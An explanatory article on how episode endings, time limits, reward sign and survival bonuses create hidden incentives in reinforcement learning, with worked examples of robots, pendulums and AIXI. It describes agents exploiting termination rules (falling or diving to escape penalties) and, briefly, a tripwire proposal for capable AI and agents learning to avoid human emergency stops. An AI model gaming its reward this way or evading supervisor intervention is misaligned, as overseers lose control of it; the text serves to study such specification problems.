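# Episode Termination and Time Limits as Hidden Rewards in Reinforcement Learning

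## How an episode ends, and what its end is worth to the agent

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number, and the designer of the training decides which events earn it. Training usually runs in episodes. In each one, the program starts from some initial situation and acts until something ends the attempt, then the situation resets and a new attempt begins. The rules for ending an episode can shape what the program learns as much as the reward does, because an ending cuts off all later rewards, whether positive or negative. An ending therefore acts as a penalty that nobody wrote into the reward function if the program would have gained reward by continuing, but it benefits the program if only negative rewards remained.

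### A robot that earns reward by walking

One example illustrates most of the vocabulary. In *Reset Dependence Is Embodied*, Qiu, Yang and Cygan (2026) train simulated robots to walk forward across flat ground. The learning program is the agent, and everything it cannot change at will is the environment. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) count even a robot's motors and joints as part of the environment.

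At each time step, the agent receives the state, a description of the current situation. For these robots, the state consists of the torso's height and orientation, the joint angles and the velocities. The agent then chooses an action, which here is a set of joint torques, and the environment returns a reward and the next state. There are fifty steps per second. The reward is the forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, so a robot moving at one metre per second receives about 1 on every step. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called the policy, and it learns by changing that rule.

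An episode is one run of the agent in its environment, from a reset to an ending. Under the standard rule of Qiu and colleagues, an episode ends when the torso drops below a fifth of its starting height or after 1,000 steps (20 seconds), whichever comes first. A fall carries no penalty, and the height rule affects only whether there is a next step, not the reward for any step.

Designers have practical reasons for ending episodes. A reset gives the agent a new starting state, and Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, found that resets also help agents that explore too weakly to escape bad states on their own. Ending an episode early saves time that would be spent in hopeless states. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025) describes a system that trains simulated animals to imitate recorded movements and stops a run once the body has strayed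 too far from the recording, to keep unrecoverable states out of the training data. Some tasks, such as a game of chess, also have a natural end.

### Return, discounting and value

An agent that looked only at the next reward would walk badly, since a reckless stride can pay well and still put the robot on the floor. The agent therefore maximises the return, which is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on. This sum usually gives later rewards less weight. With a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, the return at time t is

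Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Each additional step of delay multiplies a reward's present value by γ. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). At γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

Discounting also keeps the return finite even if an episode never ends. Without it, a robot that never fell would have an infinite return whether it earned 1 or 2 per step. With it, the return for earning 1 per step forever is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99 and 10 when γ is 0.9.

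The value of a state, V(s), is the return that the agent can expect from that state under its policy. The same upright pose has a higher value for a robot that walks well than for one that is about to trip. The return from now on is the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step on, so the value of a state must equal the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Sutton and Barto build most of their theory on this relation, the Bellman equation.

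### Termination as a future of zeros

The return of an episode that ends can still be written as an infinite sum. The usual method is to imagine that when the task ends, the agent enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves and where the reward is 0 at every step. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a run that earns +1, +1, +1 and then ends. Every later reward is 0, so the undiscounted total is 3 whether one stops counting at the third reward or continues forever. With γ = 0.99, the return is 2.97.

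A termination is an ending that is part of the task, such as the agent falling or reaching a goal. The state it leads to has a value of 0 by definition, so the learning algorithm treats the end of the episode as if every later reward were 0.

The absorbing state is only a mathematical convenience, and *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) shows that a discount of 0 can replace it. The paper's example is a chain of three states in which every step gives a reward of −1 and a move to the right from the third state ends the episode. Instead of entering an absorbing state, the agent goes from the third state straight back to the first, and only that transition has a discount of 0. The last move is then worth −1 + 0 × V(first state) = −1, the same as with an absorbing state. This version makes explicit that a new episode follows, but its rewards don't count toward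 the return from the previous one. If a robot falls and is reset, for example, the return from before the fall includes no rewards from after the reset.

Uncertain endings can be treated the same way. If every step has a probability p of ending the episode, the expected future value is multiplied by 1 − p at each step, just as if γ were smaller. A small risk of termination can therefore greatly reduce value if it recurs at every step. With γ = 0.99, a robot that receives a reward of 1 per step and has a 1% chance of a fall ending the episode at each step has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50, which is half the value of a robot that never falls.

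### Ending compared with continuing

Everything that a termination does to the agent's incentives comes from one comparison. Once the agent has collected the reward for its current action, an ended episode has 0 left to offer, and a continuing one has the value of the next state. With the reward r of the action itself included, the two sides are:

- ending: r + γ × 0 = r
- continuing: r + γV(s′), where s′ is the next state

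The best policy takes the action with the higher expected return. If an action that ends the episode and one that continues to s′ earn the same immediate reward r, ending lowers the agent's expected return by γV(s′) when V(s′) is positive and raises it by γ|V(s′)| when V(s′) is negative.

Suppose the walking robot can throw itself forward, earning 5 on that step but crashing and ending the episode. An ordinary stride earns 1 and keeps the robot walking. At γ = 0.99, continuing to walk is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while the dive is worth 5. The robot therefore does better by staying up, even though the reward function contains no penalty for falling. The size of this implicit penalty depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.8, walking is also worth 5, so the two choices are equally good, and at any lower γ the robot should dive.

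The penalty also depends on how good the agent already is. Early in training, when the robot falls after three steps whatever it does, the careful stride leads to a return of 2.97 and the dive is the better choice. Ending the episode loses the agent little because it would have earned little reward afterward. As the policy improves, the agent has more future reward to lose, so the same termination rule deters it more even though the reward function hasn't changed.

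*ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026) names this effect the "hidden collision penalty". The paper studies a one-tenth-scale car that learns to drive fast on a real track. After most collisions, a recovery controller backs the car away from the wall and driving resumes within a few seconds, but the conventional method still treats the collision as a termination. The paper derives the resulting penalty as the value of the state in which driving resumes, discounted by the number of steps up to the crash and through the recovery. For illustration, if the crash comes on the current step, the recovery takes 20 steps, the resumed driving is worth 100 and γ is 0.99, then the delay alone lowers the car's return by about 18, while termination lowers it by 99. The gap widens as recovery gets faster, because termination then discards more reward that the car could still have earned.

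### Learning values by bootstrapping

The comparison requires V(s′), which the agent doesn't know at the start of training. It could wait until the episode ends, add up the rewards and correct its estimates. With bootstrapping, it can correct them sooner by using the estimated value of the next state in place of the rewards it has not yet observed.

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Temporal-Difference Learning*, explain the idea with a drive home from work. The driver leaves the office expecting a trip of 30 minutes. Five minutes later the driver reaches the car, notices rain, and now expects another 35. There is no need to get home before revising the first guess. Five minutes gone plus 35 to come makes 40, which is a better estimate than 30, and the driver can adopt it on the spot. (The trip in their example ends up taking 43.)

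In symbols, after an action that earns r and leads to s′, the agent moves its estimate V(s) part of the way towards a target:

- on an ordinary step, the target is r + γV(s′)
- at a termination, the target is r

The second line is the first with V(s′) set to 0. Suppose the robot's estimate for some pose is 50 and each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the target. An ordinary stride that earns 1 and leads to a pose with an estimate of 60 gives a target of 60.4, so the estimate rises to about 51. If the robot falls instead, the target is 1 and the estimate drops from 50 to about 45. The next time the robot passes through the preceding pose, the target there is also lower, about 45.6 instead of 50.5. The effect of the fall spreads backwards in this way, one step per update, to the movements that led to it.

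Every target except the one at termination depends on a further estimate, which may be wrong. The value at termination is exactly zero, like the driver's remaining time on arrival, and the algorithm never revises it. If the designer assigns that zero to a moment when the future still had value, no amount of further experience will correct the mistake.

### Truncation, and the four ways an episode can end

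An episode is truncated when it ends for a reason unrelated to the task. For example, the training programme might stop an episode at step 1,000 while a robot is still walking and has neither failed nor finished. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a widely used library of training environments, ties termination to the state the agent has reached and truncation to a time limit. The library's documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Env*, defines truncation more broadly to include any condition outside the task, such as a robot physically leaving its permitted area.

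The rewards that would have followed a truncation still count, even though the episode stops before the agent collects them, so the target is r + γV(s′), as on any ordinary step. For the steady walker at γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 99 = 100 after a truncation but only 1 after a termination, so an algorithm that confuses the two learns incorrect values.

The choice between termination and truncation also changes which behaviour is best, as Towers and colleagues show with a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the car should cross the line as soon as possible, even at a speed that would put it into the wall just afterwards, because nothing after the finish counts. If the finish is a truncation, the car should drive as though the race went on, so it takes the last corner more cautiously and loses some time within the laps actually run. Which behaviour the designer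 wants depends on whether the race is really over at the finish.

An episode can end in failure, at the goal, at a time limit, or when someone outside intervenes. The designer usually defines failure by a threshold. In Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, a simulated two-legged robot, the episode ends by default when the torso's height leaves the range from 0.8 to 2 metres or the torso tilts by more than one radian, about 57 degrees. The designer also defines the goal, such as a finish line. Failure and success both terminate the episode, and the agent's future reward is then zero. Sutton and Barto note that a win and a loss in a game can share a single terminal state and differ only in the reward for reaching it. Without that difference in reward, the end of the episode is worth the same to the agent whether it succeeds or fails.

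Reaching a time limit can be a termination or a truncation, depending on the task. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of task. In one, the agent has to do its best within a fixed period, so the limit is part of the task and reaching it is a termination. In the other, the task could go on indefinitely and the limit serves only to vary the agent's experience during training, so reaching it is a truncation.

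Outside intervention is the least settled of the four. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study its simplest form, an emergency stop that a human supervisor triggers when a robot behaves unacceptably. If the stop lies outside the task, it is a truncation, and Pardo and colleagues would bootstrap there, as they would at any ending the environment did not cause. But a designer who wants the agent to treat a stop as a failure can record it as a termination instead. For the steady walker, recording the stop this way lowers the target for its last step from 100 to 1.

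## Why the sign of the reward decides whether an agent seeks or avoids the end

Termination is worth 0, so an agent gains by ending its episode whenever it expects the remaining rewards to total less than 0. That total depends partly on where the designer sets the zero of the reward scale. Moving the zero doesn't change which behavior is best in a task that never ends, but in a task that can end, subtracting the same number from every reward can turn an agent that stays upright into one that falls over as soon as it can.

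### What a constant does to the return

Suppose the designer adds a constant c to the reward on every step. An episode of T steps then returns its old total plus

c + γc + γ²c + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

Without discounting, the extra return is cT. In both cases, it depends only on the episode's length. If all episodes have the same length, every policy gains the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. The same is true if no episode ever ends, because γᵀ shrinks to 0 and every policy gains c/(1 − γ).

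If the agent's actions affect the episode length T, adding a constant c to the reward at every step rewards longer episodes when c is positive and penalizes them when c is negative. With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, the constant adds 9.6 to the return of a 10-step episode and 63.4 to that of a 100-step episode. With c = −1, it subtracts those amounts, so the shorter episode loses less.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent on a grid that receives −1 for each step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is to take the shortest route. If the designer adds 2 to every reward, the agent receives +1 for each step, and every optimal policy avoids the goal.

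Some designers choose the sign with this in mind. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) trained agents to fly a simulated jet, using rewards that a program inferred from comparisons between pairs of flights. Such comparisons don't determine what constant to add to every reward, so the researchers could choose the sign. They made all the rewards negative for a landing task, where an ending usually meant success, so that the agent would not prolong the flight. They used positive rewards for two tasks of fixed length, following and chasing another aircraft, and correctly called that choice arbitrary, since the agent could not change when the episode ended.

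### The smallest case, and a slightly larger one

The smallest task that shows the effect has one state and two actions. "Continue" gives a reward of r and keeps the agent in the same state, and "end" gives a reward of 0 and terminates the episode. Continuing forever is worth r/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, that is 100 if r is +1 and −100 if r is −1, while ending is worth 0 in both cases. The size of r does not affect the choice. At r = −0.001, continuing forever is worth only −0.1, but the best action is still to end the episode immediately.

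In most tasks the rewards vary from step to step, and whether the agent seeks or avoids the end depends on the sign of V(s′), the value of continuing. An agent will accept a reward of −1 on each of ten steps if a reward of 100 follows. The phrase "the sign of the reward" is exact only when all the rewards have the same sign.

Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, a set of university lecture notes, works through a classic example in which the endings themselves carry rewards. A robot starts in the top-left corner of a grid with three rows and four columns. The right-hand column has two exits, one paying +1 and the other −1. A move goes where the robot intends 80% of the time and slips to one side or the other 10% of the time each. Entering any ordinary square gives a fixed reward, and changing that one number changes the best policy:

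| Reward per ordinary square | Best policy |
|---|---|
| above 0 | avoid both exits |
| between −0.0221 and 0 | head for the +1 exit, taking no risk of slipping into the other |
| −0.04 | head for the +1 exit by the safer route, even when it is longer |
| between −0.4278 and −0.0850 | take the shortest route to the +1 exit and accept the risk |
| below −1.6284 | generally take the nearest exit, even if it pays −1 |

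The top-right corner shows why the last row holds. From there the −1 exit is one move away and the +1 exit is four. The longer trip passes through three ordinary squares, whose rewards total almost −5, while the better exit's reward is only 2 higher. When the reward per square is just below zero, the best action in that corner is to push against the outer wall until a slip carries the robot left. Each bump reduces the total reward only slightly, but if the robot tried to move left directly, it could slip down into the −1 exit.

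Gao sets γ to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple, which puts the last change of policy at a reward per square of exactly 0. With γ = 0.99, staying on the grid forever would be worth 100 times the reward per square, so a robot beside the +1 exit should leave unless that reward is more than 0.01. The threshold between seeking and avoiding the end is zero only when the ending gives no reward or the agent doesn't discount.

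### Reward on every step and reward at the end

A negative reward at every step encourages an agent to end the episode sooner. A negative reward that comes only at the end encourages the agent to delay the end, provided that it discounts future rewards. At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a final reward of −100 is worth −100 if it comes now but only about −37 if it comes 100 steps later. A final reward of +100 shrinks at the same rate, so the agent gains by collecting it sooner.

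One formula covers both effects. Let each of the T steps pay r, and let the last one pay an additional F. The return is

G = r/(1 − γ) + γᵀ⁻¹ × [F − γr/(1 − γ)]

The length T appears only in γᵀ⁻¹, which shrinks as the episode gets longer, so the agent should end the episode soon if the bracket is positive and delay if it is negative. With no final reward (F = 0), the bracket is positive exactly when r is negative. With no reward per step (r = 0), the bracket equals F. When both rewards are present, the sign of the bracket depends on their sizes. For example, at r = −1 and γ = 0.99, the agent is better off ending early if the final penalty is less than 99.

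A standard exercise, balancing a hinged pole on a moving cart, can use either positive or negative rewards. According to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the episode terminates when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart runs off its track. By default, the agent receives +1 on every step. An optional setting instead gives it −1 on the terminating step and 0 on all others. In both versions the agent does better by keeping the pole up, because each extra step adds +1 in the first, and discounting shrinks the −1 the longer it is delayed in the second.

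Ignoring the time limit, the two versions are the same task at γ = 0.99. A fall on step 10 returns 9.56 in the default version and −0.914 in the other, and a fall on step 100 returns 63.4 and −0.370. By the formula above, the default return always equals 100 plus 99 times the other, so both give the same ranking of policies. This no longer holds without discounting. The default still rewards every extra step, but the alternative gives −1 to any run that ends in a fall, whether the pole stays up for 10 steps or 400, so the agent has no reason to delay the fall there.

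Moving a reward from the end of an episode to every step can therefore create an unintended incentive. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025), which trains an agent to choose ventilator settings for patients, notes that this change typically makes an agent prefer longer episodes. For these patients, that would mean longer treatment. The paper still gives one such reward, a measure of ventilator-free days, at every step because it falls to 0 as the episode approaches its maximum length. The reward for keeping the patient alive doesn't shrink like this, so the paper treats it as unsuitable to give at every step.

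### Death as missing probability

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the most general account of the sign effect. It analyzes AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every environment a computer program could produce, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but theorists use it to study what very capable agents would do.

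On each step AIXI receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than 1, which makes them a semimeasure, because some programs run forever without producing their next output and no general method can identify them all in advance. Martin and colleagues propose to interpret the shortfall, which earlier work had treated as a mathematical nuisance, as the probability that the agent dies. The agent's policy chooses each action based on the percepts so far, so an agent that gets no further percept can take no further action. Under this interpretation, if a model gives probability 0.6 to one percept, 0.3 to another and 0 to all others, the agent has a 0.1 chance of dying on that step.

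They compare this with the more familiar definition, in which death is an absorbing state. Their Theorem 5 proves that the two definitions give every policy the same value if the death state has a reward of 0. The proof relies on the fact that expected reward is the sum of each possible future's reward multiplied by its probability, so leaving a future out of the sum has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0. For example, if the agent survives the next step with probability 0.9 and then receives a reward of 1, both definitions give an expected reward of 0.9 for that step. An agent of this kind therefore acts as though death had a reward of exactly 0, even though no one specified that reward and its model doesn't explicitly represent death.

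Two further theorems apply to an agent that already knows how its environment works. By Theorem 7, if rewards are never negative, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain, immediate death. Such an action is worth 0, and by assumption some other action has a nonzero value, which must then be positive. By Theorem 8, if all rewards are negative, the agent will take a fatal action whenever one is available, because every other action is worth less than 0. Death is therefore the worst outcome for the agent when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0. The theorems don't cover rewards of mixed sign or actions that only risk death. In those cases, one has to compute the value of continuing.

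An agent that has to learn about its environment can also become too confident that it is safe. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses, that each step carries a 10% risk of death and that there is no risk. After it has survived 20 steps, the odds on the risky hypothesis have fallen to 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12 to 1. Each step it survives is evidence of safety, and it can't learn from its own death, the only event that would be evidence of danger. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, given the actions it takes, tends to 0 even if the true risk does not (Theorem 11). Its estimate for actions it has never tried can stay high. An agent that always stays back from a cliff edge gets no evidence about what happens to those who jump, and can go on believing that the jump would kill it.

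The false sense of safety applies to an agent with only one life. In the rest of the literature on episodes, agents can start again, so a simulated robot can learn from each fall.

Martin and colleagues end by tentatively proposing negative rewards as a tripwire for very capable AI, meaning a mechanism that stops an agent before it becomes dangerous. Existing tripwire proposals require someone to specify a triggering condition, and a sufficiently intelligent agent might find a way around any such condition. An agent whose rewards were all negative would need no condition, because it would have an incentive to destroy itself as soon as it could. They admit that an agent seeking its own destruction is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to do so is "a significant design challenge". The proposal also works only if the agent becomes able to destroy itself before it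 becomes able to do serious harm, which the theorems don't guarantee.

### Why shifting the rewards is usually harmless

These theorems appear to contradict the standard result that multiplying every reward by a positive number and adding a constant leaves the best policy unchanged. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) proves the part about the constant. If the designer adds (1 − γ)k to every reward, the Bellman equation still holds when every state's value rises by k. At γ = 0.99, adding 1 to every reward raises every value by 100. The values of all actions rise by the same amount, so the agent makes the same choices as before.

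The proof needs the value of every state to rise by k, but with termination, the absorbing state's value stays at 0 however the designer changes the other rewards. Multiplying the rewards doesn't cause this problem, since any multiple of 0 is 0, but adding or subtracting a constant does. When Martin and colleagues shift the rewards from the range 0 to 1 down to the range −1 to 0, they subtract 1 from everything except death, which goes from the lowest value in the range to the highest.

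The designer can fix this by shifting the reward for death by the same amount as the other rewards. If the designer adds the death state to the agent's model and lowers its per-step reward from 0 to −1, then at γ = 0.99 dying is worth −100, the same as the worst possible life, and the agent avoids death as it did before the shift.

Reward shaping theory leads to the same fix. In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole episode, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only one for the start and one for the end. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the classic theorem that such additions preserve the best policies in discounted tasks that never end. For episodic tasks, it adds the condition that the term left at the end must not depend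 on the agent's actions. Designers usually ensure this by setting Φ to 0 in every terminal state.

Adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to shaping with a potential Φ that equals −c/(1 − γ) in every state. Setting Φ to 0 at termination changes the amount added on the last step from c to c/(1 − γ). So a designer who lowers every reward by 1 at γ = 0.99 must lower the reward on the terminating step by 100 instead of 1 to keep the task unchanged. This has the same effect as continuing the episode in an absorbing state, where the agent receives an extra −1 on the terminating step and on every step after it.

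A designer can also change the terminal state's value from zero. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) recommends tuning this value when the best discounted policy differs from the policy with the highest total reward. The designer should lower it if rewards are positive, so that the agent avoids the end, and raise it if they are negative, so that the agent gets there quickly.

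Adding a constant to every reward, or subtracting one, can ruin training even when the best policy stays the same. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) trained agents to defend a simulated computer network, with a reward of 1 − c when the network was safe and −c when an attacker had compromised it, for five values of c between −0.5 and 1.5. The paper considers the best policy to be the same for all five, yet learning became "highly ineffective" when c was not 0. The shift changed the values the agent had to estimate by −c/(1 − γ), which caused large estimation errors. Because the algorithm caps the overall size of its updates, these errors left little of each update for improving the policy. The sign of the reward was not the main factor. If training fails after a reward shift, the designer should therefore check for badly scaled values as well as for a new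 incentive to end the episode.

### Changing episode length with a constant

In *ProRL*, Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026) in effect tested the constant-shift formula directly. They trained a recommender system to lead a user's taste towards a chosen target, for example from science fiction to comedy, by building a path of up to ten items, each acceptable to the user. The system decides when to stop. A path's score can be split into the gain from each added item, and these gains were positive on average. With ordinary training, the system learned within a few hundred updates to produce paths of the maximum length, nearly identical for all users. Hou and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model where the system stops with the same probability at every step, training drives that probability towards 0 as long as the expected gain per step is positive.

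They then used Amazon book data and subtracted a fixed amount from the reward on every step, measured in standard deviations of the reward. With little or no subtraction, paths again grew to about 10 items. With 0.8 subtracted, they shrank to about 1 item, and with 1.0 to almost none. At 0.6, the length kept swinging from one round of training to the next. Subtracting the measured average gain instead, so that an extra item was worth nothing on average, gave stable paths of 3 or 4 items.

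Hou and colleagues accept that the best possible path may well be long, but they object that the system learns to lengthen paths before it learns to choose good ones. Early in training, the paths it tries differ much more in length than in quality, so it can raise its score fastest by adding items, and it settles on long, mediocre paths. Removing the average gain led to better final results as well as shorter paths.

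### False optima for a pendulum

The same trap exists in movement control, where designers often define the task as a cost to minimize. In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019) studied it using a pendulum that has to balance upright. Their controller applies a torque equal to the pendulum's angle from vertical multiplied by θ, the only adjustable number. This let them plot the average cost against θ and see where a learning algorithm might get stuck.

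The penalty on each step is the square of the angle plus the square of the torque. The best controller has θ near −0.1, which pushes the pendulum back towards upright just hard enough to overcome gravity. Another local optimum lies near θ = 0, where the controller does nothing and lets the pendulum hang. Small changes to θ from there increase the total penalty, so an algorithm that improves the controller in small steps can get stuck. For a simulated human figure, the equivalent local optimum is lying on the ground to save effort.

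Hämäläinen and colleagues then terminated the episode whenever the angle exceeded 2 radians, about 115 degrees. The pendulum could no longer hang, which removed the old false optimum, but a new one appeared at θ = 0.5. That controller pushes the pendulum away from upright and over the limit, which stops the penalties. By rough arithmetic, a pendulum hanging straight down incurs a penalty of about 9.9 per step, or nearly 2,000 over 200 steps. The controller at θ = 0.5 incurs at most 5 per step within the limit, so if it crosses the limit in 30 steps, its total is no more than about 150. Balancing incurs an even smaller total, but an algorithm that starts on the wrong side of the hump between the two solutions has to go through higher penalties to reach it.

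Three changes each removed the new false optimum. The first was a penalty on the terminating step, and the second was a survival bonus on every other step. The third converted the costs into rewards that are never negative. It replaced the squared angle x² with e^(−x²), which is 1 when the pendulum is upright and approaches 0 as it tips, and treated the torque in the same way. With any of these changes, termination helped because it kept the agent from leaving the pendulum hanging, without giving the agent a reason to end the episode early.

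They recommend combining termination with non-negative rewards as a default, because the designer has no bonus or penalty to tune. They also warn about rewards that mix positive and negative terms without balancing them well. The walking robot's reward, forward speed minus effort, is of this kind. A robot that has not yet learned to move forward gets no reward for speed but is still penalized for effort, so until it improves, falling prevents further penalties by ending the episode.

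Following this recommendation can slow optimisation. When Hämäläinen and colleagues optimised whole sequences of torques for the pendulum, progress was slower with the converted rewards than with the plain costs. They also examined a simulated humanoid, ending its episodes when any part of the body other than the feet touched the ground, and found that termination again removed false optima. That check compared training with and without termination, so it is evidence that ending episodes early helps, but the evidence for the new false optimum comes from the pendulum.

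## Ending the episode on failure: survival bonuses and failure penalties

When a fall ends the episode, the character gets no further reward. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trains simulated characters to copy recorded movements, ends episodes this way. Losing the remaining reward discourages falling if the character already walks well, but a beginner might not have earned any more reward even if it had stayed upright.

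Suppose a walking robot early in training receives a reward of 0.2 per step for shuffling forward and a penalty of 0.5 per step for effort. At γ = 0.99, staying up forever gives a discounted return of −30, and falling avoids nearly all of that loss by ending the episode. Designers usually respond by rewarding the robot for staying up, removing negative rewards, or adding an explicit penalty for falling.

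### Paying the robot to stay up

A survival bonus is a positive constant added to the reward on every step before a fall, so it favours longer episodes. For the beginner that loses 0.3 per step, any bonus above 0.3 makes staying up better than falling.

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tested survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a version of Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot. The rest of the reward favors forward speed and penalizes effort, unnecessary collisions and joints close to their limits. For each bonus, they did ten training runs with TD3, a common algorithm that learns a policy and a value estimate together. They then tested every policy without the bonus, so that a larger bonus could not itself raise the score.

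The robots trained with a survival bonus of 1, the simulator's default, scored far higher than the others. With no bonus, training got stuck on falling forward, which earns some reward for forward speed before the episode ends. With a bonus of 5, the robots learned to balance but never took a step.

A large survival bonus discourages walking. Suppose walking earns 1 more per step than standing, but the walker falls with probability p on each step, while a standing robot never falls. With a bonus of b per step and γ = 0.99, walking is better only if p is below 1/(99b). That means fewer than one fall per 99 steps on average at b = 1, and fewer than one per 495 at b = 5. A robot that is still learning to walk falls more often than that, so it does better by standing still. Walking without ever falling would beat standing at any bonus, but the agent has to go through a long period of worse returns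 to learn it.

The bonus also has to suit the robot's control method. In another experiment, Reda and colleagues let the policy choose target angles for the joints instead of torques. The robot could then stand by choosing the same angles at every step, so training got stuck on standing more easily, most severely on Walker2D. They avoided this by first training the robot from a wider range of starting poses. The bonus experiment tested three values on one robot with one algorithm, so it is good evidence that a bonus can be too small or too large, but not that 1 is the right size elsewhere.

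A training algorithm can also introduce an unintended survival bonus. Soft actor-critic (SAC) gives the agent an extra "entropy reward" for keeping its actions random, which helps it explore. If this reward is positive, the agent collects more of it in a longer episode. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (2022) tested SAC on a two-legged robot. The robot earns 300 in total for reaching a distant goal, and falling ends the episode with a reward of −100. SAC learned much more slowly and had lower final performance than a version that shifted the entropy reward to average zero. On a harder course with pits and stairs, even the shifted version did worse than one with no entropy reward.

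### Removing negative rewards

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once. Their reward is a weighted sum of nine terms. The main ones reward the robot for moving at the commanded velocity, and others penalize large torques, abrupt joint movements and knocks to its knees or shanks. The episode ends if the robot's body hits the ground. Early in training, the robot incurs penalties before it can follow the commands, so its total reward can easily be negative.

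A common fix in legged_gym, the training code from this work, is to replace any negative total reward with zero, so the robot can't gain by falling. The *legged robot config* documentation page for LeggedGym-Ex, a library derived from that code, lists this setting as "only_positive_rewards", on by default.

This clipping also hides information from the agent, because every total below zero becomes 0. Suppose a robot earns 0.4 for following its command but loses 2.4 to penalties, for a total of −2. Moving more smoothly might halve the penalties and raise the total to −0.8, but the agent would still receive 0. Its reward rises only once the penalties fall below 0.4. The exponential rewards that Hämäläinen and colleagues recommend don't have this flat region, since a smaller error always earns at least slightly more.

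Clipping can also change which behaviour is best. Suppose a smooth gait earns 0.8 on each of ten steps, while a violent one earns −10 on the first step and 1 on each of the other nine. Without discounting, the smooth gait earns 8 in total and the violent one earns −1. Clipping raises the −10 to 0, so the violent gait then earns 9 and the agent prefers it. Clipping can remove a penalty for falling in the same way, so the designer has to add that penalty after the clipping.

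At the start of training, nearly every total is negative and is clipped to zero, so the robot earns about the same reward whether it falls or stays up. Falling reduces its reward only after it has found some movements that earn more than zero.

### How large a failure penalty must be

The third repair is to subtract a penalty P when the agent crashes. To see how large P has to be, suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. A safe policy earns 0 forever, and a reckless one earns 1 on each of k steps and then crashes unavoidably. The reckless policy's return is

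(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) − γᵏP

The factor γᵏ appears because the penalty comes k steps later. The safe policy is better if this return is negative, which means that

P > (1 − γᵏ)/((1 − γ)γᵏ)

| Steps before the crash | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | No discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.7 | 10.6 | 10 |
| 100 | about 376,000 | 173 | 100 |

The penalty has to cancel the k rewards that came before it. With discounting, it also has to make up for its own delay, so the required size grows exponentially with k. A short-sighted agent therefore needs a larger penalty, even though it has less future reward to gain, because it discounts a crash 100 steps away to almost nothing.

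Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, prove a general version of this threshold. They count a state as irrecoverable if nothing has gone wrong yet but no action can prevent it, as when a car is already too close to a pedestrian to stop. Their proof assumes that the environment is deterministic and that a violation follows within H steps of entering any irrecoverable state. After a violation, the agent pays a cost C on every step forever. If the rewards range from r_min to r_max, the best policy always takes safe actions when

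C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1, with H = 10 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.106. A penalty of 0.106 on every step forever is equivalent to a single penalty of 10.6, the figure in the table.

Thomas and colleagues built an algorithm on this result. It learns to predict how the robot will move, looks ten steps ahead, and recalculates C from the smallest and largest rewards it has seen. They removed the survival bonus from the three robots that normally receive one, because the bonus would already have rewarded avoiding falls. Their algorithm matched or beat the reward of several other safety methods with a fraction of the violations. When they set C by hand, a larger value reduced violations but slowed learning of the task.

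*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a finite threshold exists under similar assumptions: deterministic dynamics, bounded rewards and a limit on how long an unavoidable failure can take to arrive. With any penalty above the threshold, the best policy never fails if failure is avoidable, and it earns as much as any policy that never fails. For the example in the table with k = 10 and γ = 0.99, the paper's formula gives 11.6 instead of 10.6, because it allows the agent one more reward on the failing step.

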